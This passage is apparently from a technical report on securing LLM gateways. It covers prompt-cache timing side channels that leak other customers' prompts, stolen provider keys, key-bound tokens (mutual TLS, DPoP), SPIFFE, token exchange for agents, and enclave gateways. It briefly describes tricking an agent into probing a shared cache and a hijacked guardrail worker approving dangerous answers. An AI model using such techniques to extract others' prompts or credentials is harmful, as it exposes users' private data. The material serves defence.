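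Information can also leak between customers, or tenants, without a break-in. A model has to process the prompt before it answers, which takes a lot of computation. Many prompts start with the same text, such as an agent's instructions, so providers save the results for that text and reuse them, a technique called prompt caching or prefix caching. The first word of the answer arrives sooner when saved results are reused, so the delay can reveal whether someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

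Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from a "victim" account. Then, from an "attacker" account, they sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and timed the first token of the answer. In each test, they compared 250 of these times with 250 for new random prompts, which could not have been in the cache. They reported caching only if the difference had less than a one in 100 million chance of arising without caching.

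The audit found caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache among all customers for at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did so only for an embedding model, and its chat model shared a cache only within each customer's organisation. The eighth provider, Anthropic, also shared its cache only within each organisation, as its documentation stated. The largest tests on chat models cost less than $9 each.

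Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days to respond. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its search model before the paper came out.

Confirming a guess is much easier than reading an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts one token at a time and failed, because one wrong token ruins the attempt and each guess enters the cache, which spoils the next measurement. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) cites three attacks that reconstructed victims' prompts with 100% success, but Gu and colleagues note that earlier attacks of this kind ran mainly in simulated, controlled environments. One needed more than 200 measurements per token and required the researchers to clear the cache between them. The more realistic risk is to a prompt the attacker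 mostly knows already, such as a company form with one private field.

A gateway can undo the separation that providers keep between customers' caches. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025, both directly and through OpenRouter, a commercial gateway. None of the three providers shared a cache between two customers who connected directly. Fahey reported sharing at all three when the customers went through OpenRouter, which used its own provider accounts for everyone. The sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys.

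The evidence is strong for Groq and Fireworks. At Groq, every test showed reused text, and at Fireworks the difference in timing was far too large to be chance. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, where 4.8% of requests (about 12 in 250) showed reuse, below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for this kind of evidence. Still, two random prompts would almost never share a long opening, so even a few hits suggest some sharing. OpenRouter acknowledged the report, but Fahey does not describe a fix.

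A company's own gateway has the same problem if all its teams share one provider account. The company should give each team a separate key and a separate account or workspace at each provider. Separate keys limit what a thief gets and let administrators cut off one team, but Gu and colleagues found that different users in one organisation still shared a cache. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says that since 5 February 2026 each workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account, has had its own cache on Anthropic's service and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Anthropic says caches on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI are still separated by organisation, while Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* says they are separated by cloud project. The two companies may be using different names for the same boundary, but a customer who depends on the separation should test it.

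Another reason to separate keys is to stop one busy application from using up the provider's limits for the others. *Productionizing LLM Gateways*, by Manuja (2026), an engineer at the communications company Twilio, recommends dividing keys as finely as possible by route and use for this reason.

Sun and Xiao (2026) argue in *Isonomy* that even one account is too wide a boundary for sharing a cache. An attacker could trick an agent into testing for other prompts in its own company's account, a thief with a stolen key could do the same, and a reseller's customers all share one account. In their system, requests can reuse any saved work, but the server delays each answer until about when it would have arrived without the cache. In a test on eight model servers, a version that predicts how long to delay each answer kept 98.4% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing, compared with 94.5% when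 each account had its own cache. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means certainty, an attacker's advantage fell from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07. Only the operator of the model servers can install such a system, so a gateway's customers must rely on separate accounts for now.

An organisation that runs vLLM can separate caches with a "salt", a secret value that the gateway adds to each request. Only requests with the same salt share cached work. The gateway should choose the salt based on the authenticated caller and overwrite any value the client sends. It should do the same with the identifiers that clients can attach to images and other media, because a caller who reuses someone else's identifier may get an answer based on that person's image. According to vLLM, salts do not fully isolate tenants who share a server, so tenants who need full isolation should each have a separate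 copy of vLLM.

### What one compromised guardrail worker can reach

Suppose a company has four teams and uses three model providers, with a separate key for each team at each provider. Its gateway also connects to three tools, each with its own credential, and to one outside filter service. An attacker finds a flaw in the guardrail code that calls the filter service and can now run any program where that code runs.

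The table compares a single-process gateway with one divided as described above. Both have the same secrets, so the difference comes only from the boundaries. The count assumes that the single process can read every secret and reach the metadata service. For the divided gateway, it assumes that the attacker can't break out of the sandbox and that the network rules work. The count leaves out the tokens of callers using the gateway at the time.

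| What the attacker can reach | Single process | Divided gateway |
|---|---:|---:|
| Provider keys | 12 | 0 |
| Tool credentials | 3 | 0 |
| Key to the outside filter service | 1 | 1 |
| Master key, database login and log login | 3 | 0 |
| Cloud credential from the metadata service | 1 | 0 |
| **Total secrets** | **20** | **1** |
| Providers and tools | 6 | 0 |
| Outside filter service | 1 | 1 |
| Admin interface, usage database, logs and metadata service | 4 | 0 |
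| **Total services** | **11** | **1** |

Even in a divided gateway, an attacker who controls the screening worker can read any text it screens, approve dangerous answers or block everything. A separate worker for each team would limit the damage to one team. The attacker might also smuggle prompts out through the filter service, but a worker that runs only local code would need no key or outside connection.

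The result also depends on where the attack starts. An intruder in the provider-key store would get all 12 provider keys. If the company ran a separate store for each provider, an intruder in one of them would get four.

Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, offer a way to add up such cases. For each component *x*, they multiply *p(x)*, the chance that an attacker compromises it in a given period, by *W(x)*, the total importance of everything the attacker could then reach. The blast radius is the sum:

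**B = Σ p(x) × W(x)**

Suppose each of the gateway's eight parts has a 2% chance of compromise in a year, and each secret has an importance of 1. If all the parts run in a single process, a flaw in any of them exposes all 20 secrets, so B is 8 × 0.02 × 20, or 3.2. If the company divides the gateway so that each secret sits in exactly one part, B falls to 0.02 × 20, or 0.4. The 2% is illustrative, but the eightfold reduction holds for any probability that is the same for every part.

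Taipale and Lainio got more modest results when they modelled a set of services with one to six trust domains, each with its own source of credentials. Using several domains reduced the average expected damage by up to 36% compared with one. Their starting point was already safer than a single-process gateway, because taking over one ordinary service did not automatically expose all the others.

Their definition of a trust domain also shows why parts of a network that look separate may not be. If two parts accept credentials from the same issuer, an attacker who controls the issuer can enter both. Dividing a gateway therefore gives much less protection if one master key opens every part. In 195 of 230 artificial test cases, Taipale and Lainio got a smaller blast radius by planning boundaries and credentials together than by drawing the boundaries first.

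For most gateways, the added delay should be small compared with the seconds a model often takes to answer. Taipale and Lainio tested authentication designed to resist quantum computers and found that crossing a boundary added between 0.03 milliseconds per call on a local connection and 15.6 milliseconds on a slow, unreliable one.

These delays have been measured, as have the cache leaks that Gu and colleagues and Fahey found, but the claim that dividing a gateway makes breaches smaller rests mostly on an argument from design. Taipale and Lainio invented the risks in their model and left out poisoned software and attacks that spread without credentials, both of which matter for gateways. CERT/CC and vLLM recommend segmentation because of how the attacks work, and neither compares real breaches with and without it. The design argument is still strong, because attackers have read every secret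 they could find inside LiteLLM's process.

### One central gateway, many small ones, or none

A company can divide its gateway into parts and still run it as a single gateway that everyone shares. NIST's *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (2025) compares this with two alternatives. In the distributed pattern, each application has its own gateway. In the hybrid pattern, a central gateway handles common tasks such as authentication and rate limits, and each application team handles its own authorisation and request checks. NIST considers all three patterns capable of providing the protections it recommends.

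The advantage of a central gateway is consistency. Security staff can watch and audit one place, one team is responsible for it, and application developers have nothing extra to run. But an outage stops every application at once. One team's faulty settings can crash the gateway for everybody, and the controls that prevent this slow down changes. NIST also warns that an attacker inside the network may be able to bypass a central gateway. Hybrid gateways avoid most of the shared outages but make it harder to check that every team enforces the rules.

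Manuja argues that companies often want central governance more than a central gateway. Each application can keep its own gateway while shared plug-ins coordinate budgets and rate limits, and one team can still manage all the gateways. This advice rests on an engineer's experience, not measurements, but it separates the decision to centralize governance from the decision to centralize the gateway, which companies tend to make together.

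Splitting one gateway into many protects mainly against the worst case and does not necessarily reduce the expected damage. Suppose one central gateway holds all of a company's keys and has a 2% chance of a breach each year. If the company replaces it with ten gateways that each hold a tenth of the keys and have the same 2% chance, the expected damage stays the same. The chance of at least one breach rises to about 18%, but each breach exposes only a tenth of the keys. Taipale and Lainio's model gives the same result for identical credential issuers.

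Separate gateways limit a breach only if they fail separately. If ten copies of LiteLLM install the same poisoned package, all ten fail together. Each copy also has to be upgraded, and an attacker can get in through one that somebody forgot. For a company with several teams, a reasonable compromise is to share one set of rules and one audit log but run a separate gateway for each team or each level of data sensitivity. The company should install updates on one gateway before the rest, so that a bad release doesn't reach all of them at once.

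Some organisations don't need a gateway. Connecting directly to the provider removes a component that reads every prompt and holds every key, along with that component's software supply chain. Direct connections also kept customers' caches separate at all three providers Fahey tested. A small company with one provider can give each team its own workspace and key.

The company then loses its single place to screen prompts, record calls, switch providers and cut off a user. Provider keys also end up on developers' machines, where malware such as the March version of LiteLLM searches for them. A gateway is worth the risk when a company uses several providers or has to screen or record every prompt.

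## How can callers and programs be tied to cryptographic keys?

A divided gateway only works if each part can identify who is connecting to it. Most gateways and model providers identify callers by a string sent with the request, such as an API key. If malware copies a key from a developer's laptop, an attacker in another country can send a request with it. The server looks up the key, finds the developer's account and budget, and answers. It can't distinguish the attacker from the developer by the key alone.

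An operator can give the key an expiry date, which limits how long a thief can use it. The operator can also accept the key only from certain network addresses, but that doesn't stop a thief who already runs code inside the company. Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* reports that long-term keys for Amazon Bedrock leaked into public GitHub repositories within two weeks of their launch.

Public-key cryptography allows a better test. The caller signs fresh data with a private key that it never sends, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key. The server accepts a key-bound token only if the caller also proves in this way that it holds the private key.

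The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has published two ways to bind a token to a key. Both extend OAuth 2.0, a framework in which an authorisation server issues access tokens and other servers accept them. For a gateway, the authorisation server is usually the company's sign-in service or the gateway's own token service.

### Mutual TLS and certificate-bound tokens

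In an ordinary TLS connection, only the server proves its identity. It sends a certificate containing its name and public key, and uses its private key in the opening exchange of messages, called the handshake. Mutual TLS adds the same proof in the other direction:

1. The gateway asks the client for a certificate.
2. The client sends one, and signs the handshake messages with its private key.
3. The gateway checks that signature against the public key in the certificate.
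4. If the gateway uses the certificate to identify the caller, it also checks the name and whether a trusted authority issued the certificate.

Every handshake is different, so a signature recorded from one is useless in another.

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705; Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) uses this handshake to bind tokens to client certificates. When a client requests a token over mutual TLS, the authorisation server computes a SHA-256 hash of the client's certificate, a short fingerprint that no other certificate can feasibly share. The server stores the hash in the token's `x5t#S256` field. The client then calls the gateway over mutual TLS with the same certificate. The gateway hashes the certificate from the handshake and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, the gateway must reject the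 request with a 401 error.

The attacker with the developer's token would fail this comparison using their own certificate, because its hash is different. They could copy the developer's certificate, which isn't secret, but they couldn't sign the handshake without the private key.

The gateway doesn't need to trust the certificate's issuer for this check, because the hash already ties the certificate to the token. A client can even make its own certificate, so a company doesn't have to run a full certificate system just to protect tokens.

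Binding tokens to certificates has practical drawbacks. The TLS handshake happens before the client sends its token, so the gateway can't use the token's type to determine whether to request a certificate. Campbell and colleagues expect many operators to require mutual TLS for everything on a server, or to use a separate address for mutual TLS. Web browsers often show an intrusive selection window when a server requests a certificate. Replacing a certificate also invalidates every token bound to it.

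More seriously, mutual TLS proves possession of the key only to the machine where the connection ends. If a load balancer ends the TLS connection, as in Anthropic's production set-ups, the gateway behind it takes no part in the handshake. Campbell and colleagues allow this arrangement but do not specify how the load balancer should pass on the certificate details securely.

A common solution is for the load balancer to put the details in an extra HTTP header, but anyone who can reach the gateway directly can forge that header. To prevent forgery, the load balancer has to delete any copy the client sends, and the gateway has to accept the header only over an authenticated connection from the load balancer. Alternatively, the load balancer can forward the encrypted connection without decrypting it, but then it can't route requests by their contents.

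### DPoP

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, or RFC 9449 (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), has the client prove in each HTTP request that it holds a key, so the proof still works when a load balancer ends the TLS connection. DPoP is designed for clients that can't easily use mutual TLS, such as browser applications. The client creates a key pair, and the authorisation server binds the token to the public key. The client then sends a new signed proof with every request as a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is a signed list of named fields.

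| Field | What it contains | What the gateway checks |
|---|---|---|
| `typ` | The fixed value `dpop+jwt` | The client signed this JWT as a DPoP proof and for no other purpose |
| `alg` | The signature algorithm | It is a public-key algorithm that the gateway accepts, and never `none` |
| `jwk` | The client's public key | The signature matches it, and it contains no private key |
| `jti` | A unique identifier | No earlier request used it (an optional check) |
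| `htm` | The HTTP method, such as POST | It matches the request |
| `htu` | The request's address, without any query | It matches the request |
| `iat` | The time of creation | It is recent, preferably within seconds or minutes |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token | It matches the token in the request |
| `nonce` | An unpredictable value from the gateway, if it supplied one | It matches a recent value |

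The gateway also checks that the request has exactly one well-formed proof with all the required fields. Finally, it compares the public key in the proof with the one bound to the token. This comparison stops the attacker, who can sign a valid proof with a new key but can't make that key match the one bound to the stolen token.

The attacker may also have captured one of the developer's proofs, perhaps from a log or from the unencrypted hop behind a load balancer. The address, method, token hash and key are all correct, so the gateway has to rely on the proof's age and identifier to detect the copy. If the gateway accepts proofs for two minutes and remembers each identifier for that long, it rejects the copy. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that strict single use may not be feasible when several servers share an address but not memory.

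A captured DPoP proof is more useful to an attacker at an LLM gateway than at most services. In a typical application, tying the proof to an address limits what a thief can do with it. But a coding agent sends nearly every prompt as a POST to one address, and DPoP doesn't sign the request body, so a captured proof works for any prompt the attacker writes until it expires. A gateway that runs as several copies should keep the identifiers of used proofs in a store that all the copies can read, so that each copy can reject a reused proof.

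Whoever controls the client can also sign proofs in advance by giving them a future date. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer and uses them elsewhere to get around the bank's audit controls. The gateway can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a nonce, because nobody can sign a value that the gateway hasn't chosen yet. The first request then takes an extra round trip, but the gateway can include later nonces in its ordinary responses.

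The table follows the same theft through all three kinds of credential.

| What the attacker has | Ordinary API key | Certificate-bound token | DPoP-bound token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credential alone | Works | Fails, because the certificate's hash doesn't match | Fails, because the attacker's key doesn't match |
| The credential and a copy of one earlier request | Works | Fails, because the attacker can't sign a new handshake | Works only if the proof is still recent and the gateway doesn't track identifiers |
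| The credential and the private key | Works | Works until the token expires or someone revokes it | Works until the token expires or someone revokes it |
| Control of the owner's machine, with the private key in a security chip | Works, even after the attacker loses the machine | Works while the attacker controls the machine | Works while the attacker controls the machine, and afterwards with any proofs signed in advance |

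The case in the third row is realistic. The malware in LiteLLM's March release looked for SSH keys, and a private key in a file beside the token would be just as easy to take. Keeping the key in a security chip or the operating system's protected storage stops malware from copying it.

Malware can still use the chip to sign. Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who runs code in the client can create new proofs for as long as the client is online and use them from another device. Coding agents are especially exposed because they run shell commands. Key binding is still worth having because the attacker has to keep access to the machine instead of copying a credential and using it for months.

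Binding tokens to keys also protects callers if an intruder takes over the gateway. The intruder can collect every token that arrives and could try bearer tokens on the company's other services, but a key-bound token is useless there without the caller's private key.

### Giving programs an identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE

A program such as a guardrail worker can't sign in through a browser as a developer can, so administrators usually put a password in its configuration. They then need a second secret to protect that password. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming and identifying programs without a stored password, and SPIRE is open-source software that implements it.

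A SPIFFE ID names a program and looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://example.com/gateway/forwarder`. The program proves the name is its own with a document called an SVID, which is either a JWT or an X.509 certificate, the standard kind that TLS uses. Google's draft *Mutual Authentication Using Workload Credentials* describes using X.509 SVIDs to authenticate both ends of a TLS connection.

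SPIRE works out what a program is from evidence that the machine and the platform supply:

1. A SPIRE helper on each machine proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
2. An administrator registers a rule, such as "a program running under the Kubernetes service account `forwarder` gets the forwarder's ID".
3. The forwarder starts and contacts the helper through a local connection. It presents no password.
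4. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and asks Kubernetes which service account that process runs under.
5. If the answers match the rule, the helper creates a key pair, the central server signs a certificate for it, and the helper gives both to the forwarder.
6. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper replaces it about halfway through.

The parts of a divided gateway can use these certificates to recognise one another. For example, the forwarder can accept connections only from the request path's ID. A thief who copies a certificate and its key can use them for an hour at most. The JWT form is weaker because it is a bearer token, although SPIRE makes it expire after five minutes by default.

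The evidence is only as trustworthy as the machine that supplies it. An intruder who runs code inside the forwarder gets the forwarder's identity, and an administrator with full control of the machine can get the identity of any program on it. Someone who doesn't trust that administrator needs hardware attestation of the gateway's code. A compromise of the central server is more serious, because the intruder can issue any identity in the system.

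Frequent renewal can also make certificate-bound tokens unusable before they expire. A new certificate has a new hash, so a one-hour token stops working when SPIRE replaces the certificate after about 30 minutes. The program should fetch a new token after each renewal, or use DPoP with a separate key that it keeps for longer.

### Following a request from user to tool

Suppose a developer named Dana asks a coding agent to fix a bug described in a ticket. The agent calls the gateway, which uses a tool connector to fetch the ticket. If the agent passes on Dana's token, every program along the way can do whatever that token allows, and the ticket system's log shows only Dana.

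*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines a way to trade one token for another at each step. A program sends the authorisation server a `subject_token`, which identifies the person it is working for. It can add an `actor_token`, which identifies the program that will use the new token, and can name the service it will call and the rights it needs. The server checks the tokens, applies the company's policy and issues a new token.

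The new token can express either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, it identifies only Dana, and the receiver can't tell that a program is acting for her. With delegation, it identifies Dana in the `sub` field and the program in the `act` field. Delegation suits agents better because someone investigating a deleted file will want to know whether Dana or her agent deleted it. It would also fill a gap in Anthropic's gateway, whose token identifies the developer but not the program.

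Here is one way to arrange Dana's request.

| Step | User in the token | Program in the token | Where the token works | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana signs in | Dana | None | Authorisation server | Exchange for narrower tokens |
| The agent calls the gateway | Dana | Agent | Gateway | Use one model and the ticket tool |
| The gateway calls the connector | Dana | Gateway, and before it the agent | Ticket connector | Read tickets in one project |
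| The connector calls the ticket system | Dana | Connector, and before it the gateway and the agent | Ticket system | Read one ticket |

The company's policy determines whether a new token has fewer rights than the original. Jones and colleagues say the new token might be narrower, but they leave the policy to each organisation, so a poorly configured server could issue a token with more rights. Programs can also request too much at once. A request for two rights at three services covers all six combinations, even if the program needs only two. Requesting access to one service at a time is safer.

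Exchanging a token doesn't cancel it, and cancelling it later may not cancel the tokens issued from it. Each token in the chain should therefore be short-lived and preferably bound to the key of the program that will use it. The server should also authenticate the program requesting the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. A SPIFFE identity is a natural credential for the program to present.

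The record of earlier programs is the least dependable part of the chain. Under RFC 8693, one `act` field can contain another, but servers are to base access decisions on the user and the current program, and treat earlier programs as information only. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain over several exchanges. It proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether a receiver can verify it.

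The IETF's WIMSE working group covers the related problem of how programs authenticate to one another across platforms. Transaction tokens, from the IETF's OAuth group, are short-lived signed tokens that carry the user's identity and the details of one request through a company's internal services, so those services never receive the user's original token.

These standards still have no common format for agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) describes inconsistent records of who is acting for whom, which force companies to rely on their own conventions. It proposes separating the software's registration, the person who gave permission and the program using that permission.

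Both proposals first appeared as individual drafts. IETF drafts expire after about six months unless updated, and these versions expire on 1 November and 17 December 2026. A designer in December 2026 can build on token exchange, certificate-bound tokens and DPoP, which are published standards, but the formats for agents will probably change.

### Which model providers accept short-lived identities

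The chain usually stops at the model provider, which can identify the gateway's account but not Dana. Workload identity federation lets a gateway call the provider without storing a provider key. The provider agrees to trust the customer's identity system and exchanges a token from that system for a short-lived one of its own.

An administrator first registers a trusted issuer with OpenAI and decides which outside identity may act as which service account (an account for programs). OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* lists Kubernetes, GitHub Actions, SPIFFE and the main cloud platforms among the possible sources of identity. The gateway's forwarder sends OpenAI a JWT from one of these sources, and OpenAI checks its signature, issuer, intended audience and expiry before exchanging it for a new token. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, the new token lasts an hour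 at most and never outlives the JWT. OpenAI accepts SPIFFE JWTs if they include the issuer and time of issue, which the SPIFFE standard doesn't require.

Anthropic made a similar system generally available on 17 June, as it announced in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* gives tokens a default lifetime of one hour, which administrators can set anywhere from one minute to 24 hours. Anthropic also limits a token's lifetime to twice the remaining life of the JWT. If a JWT has ten minutes left, an OpenAI token lasts up to ten minutes and an Anthropic token up to twenty.

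Google's Gemini API still uses API keys. Google has been replacing its older keys, which didn't identify the caller, with keys that each belong to a service account, and set September 2026 as the date for rejecting the older ones. The change gives administrators finer control and lets Google shut off leaked keys faster, but anyone who copies a key can still use it. *The Gemini API key abuse fix is here*, by the Google Cloud consultancy DoiT, recommends that companies in production move to Google's enterprise agent platform, which uses short-term credentials. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with X.509 certificates* explains how a program can get such credentials by presenting a certificate over mutual TLS.

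Most requests to AWS carry a signature made with a secret key, which is safer than sending the key itself. For Bedrock, AWS's *API keys* also describes two kinds of bearer key. AWS recommends short-term keys, which last up to 12 hours, for production. It recommends long-term keys, which last until a date the customer chooses, only for exploration. A signing key can still leak from wherever the customer stores it. NHIMG's *Anthropic workload identity federation exposes the limits of app-by-app IAM* mentions attackers who used stolen AWS access keys to run Anthropic's models on Bedrock.

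Commercial gateways have begun to accept outside identities from their callers. OpenRouter's *Workload identity federation* describes tokens that last at most 15 minutes, available on its business and enterprise plans. MintMCP's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar service for a gateway that connects agents to tools. Such services would suit the unattended build jobs that can't sign in to Anthropic's own gateway.

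| Service | Short-lived credential | Longest lifetime | Is that credential bound to a key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federated token | 1 hour | No, but customers can require a certificate as well |
| Anthropic | Federated token | 24 hours | No |
| Google's Gemini API | None; it uses API keys | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Amazon Bedrock | Short-term API key | 12 hours | No, but customers can sign requests instead |
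| OpenRouter | Federated token | 15 minutes | No |

All the short-lived credentials in the table are bearer tokens, so a thief can use one until it expires. They are still a large improvement on static keys. The ARTEX agents pooled working provider keys, but a pool of tokens that expire within the hour would be of little use. However, an intruder who stays inside the forwarder can keep requesting new tokens.

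OpenAI comes closest to closing the gap. Its *Mutual TLS* describes a feature that lets an administrator require every request for a project or organisation to carry an accepted client certificate as well as the usual key or token. An outsider who steals only the key can't use it. The feature also works with static keys, so a company can turn it on before moving to federation.

However, OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates (beta)* states that OpenAI authorises the certificate and the token independently. A program with any certificate that the project accepts could therefore use a token stolen from another program. Companies can reduce this risk by giving each application its own project and accepting only certificates with particular names. OpenAI also doesn't check whether a certificate's issuer has revoked it, which is another reason to use certificates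 that expire quickly.

Federation can also just move the long-lived secret elsewhere. Anthropic's *Authentication* warns that a static credential one step earlier in the chain can undermine the whole arrangement. For example, in *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, a tutorial from the identity software company WSO2, an agent logs in with an ID and a secret, receives a JWT and exchanges it for a Claude token. This removes the Anthropic key, but anyone who steals the agent's secret can follow the same steps. Identities that come from the platform, as with SPIRE or Kubernetes, avoid this problem.

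Loose matching rules are another weak point. OpenAI lets administrators match identities with a pattern such as `repo:example/*`, which could give build jobs in a company's least important code repository the same access as those in its most important one. OpenAI recommends exact matches, but these don't help if an intruder controls an approved pipeline, as happened at LiteLLM in October, because the provider would issue that pipeline a valid token.

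Old keys can also linger after a migration. If a program still has an API key in the environment variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, Anthropic's software libraries silently use it instead of the federated identity. OpenAI's Codex tries the federated identity first. In either case, the company should remove the old key from every machine and then revoke it, since a thief could still use a forgotten key.

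Administrators should also find out which action cuts off access immediately. At OpenRouter, deleting a federation rule stops new token exchanges, but existing tokens keep working for up to 15 minutes. Disabling the API key that the rule refers to stops those tokens at once, because OpenRouter checks that key on every request.

### Signing the body of a request

None of the tokens above protects the prompt. A DPoP proof covers the request's method and address, but Fett and colleagues left out the body to keep the standard simple. They rely on TLS to protect the rest, but TLS ends at the load balancer or the gateway.

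AWS shows that signing the whole request is practical. As *Creating AWS request signatures* (2021) explains, the client arranges the parameters, headers and body in a standard form, adds the time and other details, and uses its secret key to compute a code from the result. If someone changes the prompt in transit, AWS computes a different code and rejects the request.

Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024), in *HTTP Message Signatures*, or RFC 9421, offer a general version that any service can adopt. The client chooses which parts of a message to sign. To include the body, it uses a header called `Content-Digest`, which the RFC Editor published as part of a separate standard:

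1. The client hashes the body and puts the hash in `Content-Digest`.
2. It lists the parts it wants to sign, such as the method, the address, the access token and `Content-Digest`.
3. It signs those parts, along with the time and a unique value, and adds the list and the signature to the request as two more headers.
4. The receiver checks the signature, then hashes the body itself and compares the result with `Content-Digest`.

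The receiver needs both checks in the last step. The signature covers only the header, so a receiver that skips the second hash would accept a new body under the old header. The receiver should also require a minimum set of signed parts. Backman and colleagues discuss insufficient coverage and replay as security problems. If the body is signed and the receiver checks the unique value, an attacker who captures a request can't attach a different prompt to it.

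Signatures of this kind can remain valid when an intermediary adds or alters headers that the client didn't sign. But any of a gateway's usual rewrites to the body, such as translating a prompt into another provider's format, changes the hash, even if the prompt still means the same thing. The client can't avoid this by signing only the prompt, because `Content-Digest` covers the whole body, including the model's name and the settings. Signing one field would require a separate scheme that the client and the provider both support.

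When a gateway has to change a request, the practical solution is to use two signatures. The gateway checks the client's signature, makes its changes and signs the new request with its own key. The provider can then confirm that the request came from the gateway, but it has to trust the gateway about what the client wrote. If the gateway also sends the signed original to a log that it can't edit, an auditor can later compare the two versions to see what changed.

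A gateway can pass the client's signature through if it doesn't change the request. The client then has to write in the provider's format and name the exact model, and the company gives up automatic translation and fallback to other providers. The provider also has to know the client's public key and check the signature. Amazon already checks signatures on requests to Bedrock, but those signatures are made with AWS credentials, which in a gateway belong to the forwarder, not to Dana.

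## Can a client keep its prompts hidden from the gateway's operator?

A signature on a request can reveal that a gateway changed the prompt, but it doesn't stop the gateway from reading the prompt. Some program between the client and the provider has to decrypt the request to attach the provider's key. The prompt stays hidden from the gateway's operator only if that program runs where the operator can't observe it, and the client has to be able to check this before it sends anything.

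Enclaves are meant to hide prompts from the gateway's operator. An enclave is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator can't read or change. Prototype gateways have handled prompts in enclaves with little delay. However, the provider still sees the prompt, and researchers broke several kinds of enclave hardware in 2025 and 2026.

### How a client checks an enclave

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read every program's memory. An enclave uses hardware to block that access, and many designs also encrypt the memory. Intel's SGX protects a chosen region of memory, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves isolate a virtual machine from the rented server that hosts it, with only a local channel between them.

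Isolation alone doesn't help a client on another machine, because the client can't see what the enclave is running. Attestation provides that information in a signed statement:

1. When the enclave starts, the platform computes a hash of the exact program image it loaded. This hash is the enclave's measurement, and any change to the program changes it.
2. The client sends a nonce, a fresh random value.
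3. The enclave asks the platform for a statement and supplies the nonce and a hash of its own TLS certificate. The platform signs these together with the measurement.
4. The client checks that the signature traces back to the platform's vendor. It then compares the measurement with the one it expects, the nonce with the one it sent, and the certificate hash with the certificate on its current connection.

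Without the nonce, an operator could run an honest program once, save its statement and replay it later. Without the certificate hash, an operator could pass the client a genuine enclave's statement while connecting the client to an ordinary program that reads everything. Xie and colleagues tested both checks in a formal model. The proof that prompts stay secret failed when they removed the link to the connection's key. It still held when they removed the nonce, but the proofs against replay failed.

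Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is trustworthy. A program that copies every prompt to the operator's disk can still get a valid attestation statement. The client therefore needs another way to find out what the program with a given measurement does.

### AEGIS, a gateway with a small enclave

Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a router designed to keep the enclave's program small enough to check. The enclave only terminates the client's TLS connection, passes requests and answers along unchanged, and holds the list of permitted destinations. The operator's ordinary software, called the host, handles sign-in, provider accounts, billing and administration.

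A request takes the following path:

1. The coding agent sends its request to a "sidecar", a small program on the developer's own machine.
2. The sidecar checks the enclave's attestation when it opens a session, and rejects an enclave running in debug mode. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
3. The sidecar sends the prompt and the caller's gateway credential to the enclave, over a connection that uses the certificate it has just checked.
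4. The enclave gives the host the credential and a few labels, such as the model's name. The host approves the caller and returns a provider key and the name of a destination.
5. The enclave looks up that name in a table built into its image. It replaces the caller's credential with the provider's key and sends the body to the address in the table.
6. The enclave passes the answer back as it arrives, then reports token counts, status and timing to the host.

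In step 4, the host can only pick a name from the table, which has three entries in the prototype. If it could supply an address, the operator could have every prompt sent to its own server. Adding a fourth entry would change the measurement, so the sidecar would refuse to connect. The host still carries the encrypted traffic, so the enclave also checks the provider's certificate. It trusts the public certificate authorities for this, so a compromised authority could issue a false certificate that the enclave would accept.

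The order of the steps matters because a client can't take back a password it has already sent. It also matters for answers, because a coding agent may run a tool call before the rest of the answer arrives, so a signature at the end could come too late. In AEGIS, each piece of the answer travels through the connection that the sidecar has already checked.

This design has drawbacks for a company that runs its own gateway. The host can't screen or log prompts it can't read, so guardrails have to run on the developer's machine or inside the enclave, which would make the enclave larger. AEGIS also doesn't translate between providers' formats. It does much less to protect the operator from a break-in than to protect callers from the operator, because the provider keys stay on the host, where an intruder could still steal them.

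### From source code to a measurement

AEGIS links its measurement to readable source code through the following steps:

1. The operator publishes the source code and build instructions. The build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same image and therefore the same measurement.
2. The operator signs a manifest that lists the source, the instructions and the measurement, and adds it to a transparency log. This is a public record that accepts new entries but lets readers detect deleted or altered ones.
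3. The client, or its coding agent, reads the source code.
4. The client builds the image itself and checks that the measurement matches.
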